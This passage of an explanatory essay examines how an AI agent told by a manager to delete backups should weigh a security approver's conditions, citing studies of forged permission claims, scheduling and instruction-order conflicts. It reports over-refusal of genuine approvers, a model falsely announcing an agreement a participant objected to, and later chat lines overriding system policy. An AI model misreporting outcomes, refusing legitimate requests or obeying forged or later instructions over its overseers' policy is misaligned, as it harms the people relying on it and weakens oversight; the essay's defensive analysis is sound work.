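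Approvals can also be forged. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, models guarded confidential information while some users falsely claimed to have permission to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the information fell from 99.7 in the first conversation round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on protection but only 60.4 on helping people who did have permission, so a model that is hard to fool may also turn away genuine approvers. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model. In the cloud example, that would mean confirming security's consent in the approval system instead of trusting a chat message.

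Their third test is relevant to whether an agent can rely on asking. Models had to schedule meetings by finding out when each person was free. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases overall, 85.2% when participants gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they gave only part of it. Llama 3 70B, a much older model, sometimes announced an agreement even though a participant had explicitly objected. An agent can ask security about the backups only if it notices that nobody has settled the question.

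The order of instructions can matter too. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions in 1,080 scenarios. They varied only how the instructions arrived and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

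When a policy in the opening system or developer message conflicted with a later line, every model in the Qwen family followed the later line in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted. In some systems, then, the manager's chat message might override security's clause simply because it came later, even if the company had put the clause in the right place.

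### Four possible rules

The table shows what an agent would do with the backups under four simple rules. In each case the manager has told it to delete them.

| Rule | Security wrote before approving that the backups hold the only old logs | The record doesn't mention backups | A forged message says that security agrees to the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the requester | Deletes them | Deletes them | Deletes them |
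| Follow the written text | Depends on what "audit records" means in the company | The same | The same |
| Weight approvers' recorded conditions | Keeps them | Has no answer | Deletes them, unless it checks who sent the message |
| Stop and ask security | Keeps them until security replies | Keeps them until security replies | Keeps them, if it asks through the company's own approval system |

Following the requester is simple and leaves one person accountable for the result, but it would let the manager use the agent to evade the condition he accepted to get his plan approved. Security would then have reason to refuse such plans outright, as Rodriguez and Weingast expect moderate legislators to vote against bills that courts will interpret too broadly.

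Everyone involved can read the written clause, and later messages or forged approvals can't change it. The text alone would be enough if security had written "Do not delete any file containing log-in records from the past seven years". But security used the vaguer words "audit records", so the agent needs other evidence of what the clause covers.

Security's recorded reasons can supply that evidence. A comment such as "we must be able to trace every log-in for seven years" would show why the clause should cover a backup that holds the only copy of those logs. The comment should count as evidence of what the clause means, not as a further instruction, and only on matters the company has assigned to security. Otherwise approvers could control the whole plan by attaching long comments to their approvals.

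Asking works even when the record doesn't answer the question, as long as the agent asks security as well as the manager. But OpenAI warns that frequent requests for confirmation may teach users to confirm everything automatically. If a security reviewer approves fifty requests a day without reading them, her approval is no longer good evidence that she accepted any particular one.

A sensible policy would combine the last three rules. The agent would obey the written clause, use security's recorded reasons to interpret it, and ask security if it was still unsure about an action it could not undo. If it had to act before anyone could reply, it would choose the option easiest to reverse. In the example, it might move the backups to cheaper storage while it waited. If that saved $5,000 of the $8,000, total spending would fall by 19%, and the manager could ask security whether the last 1% was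 worth deleting anything.
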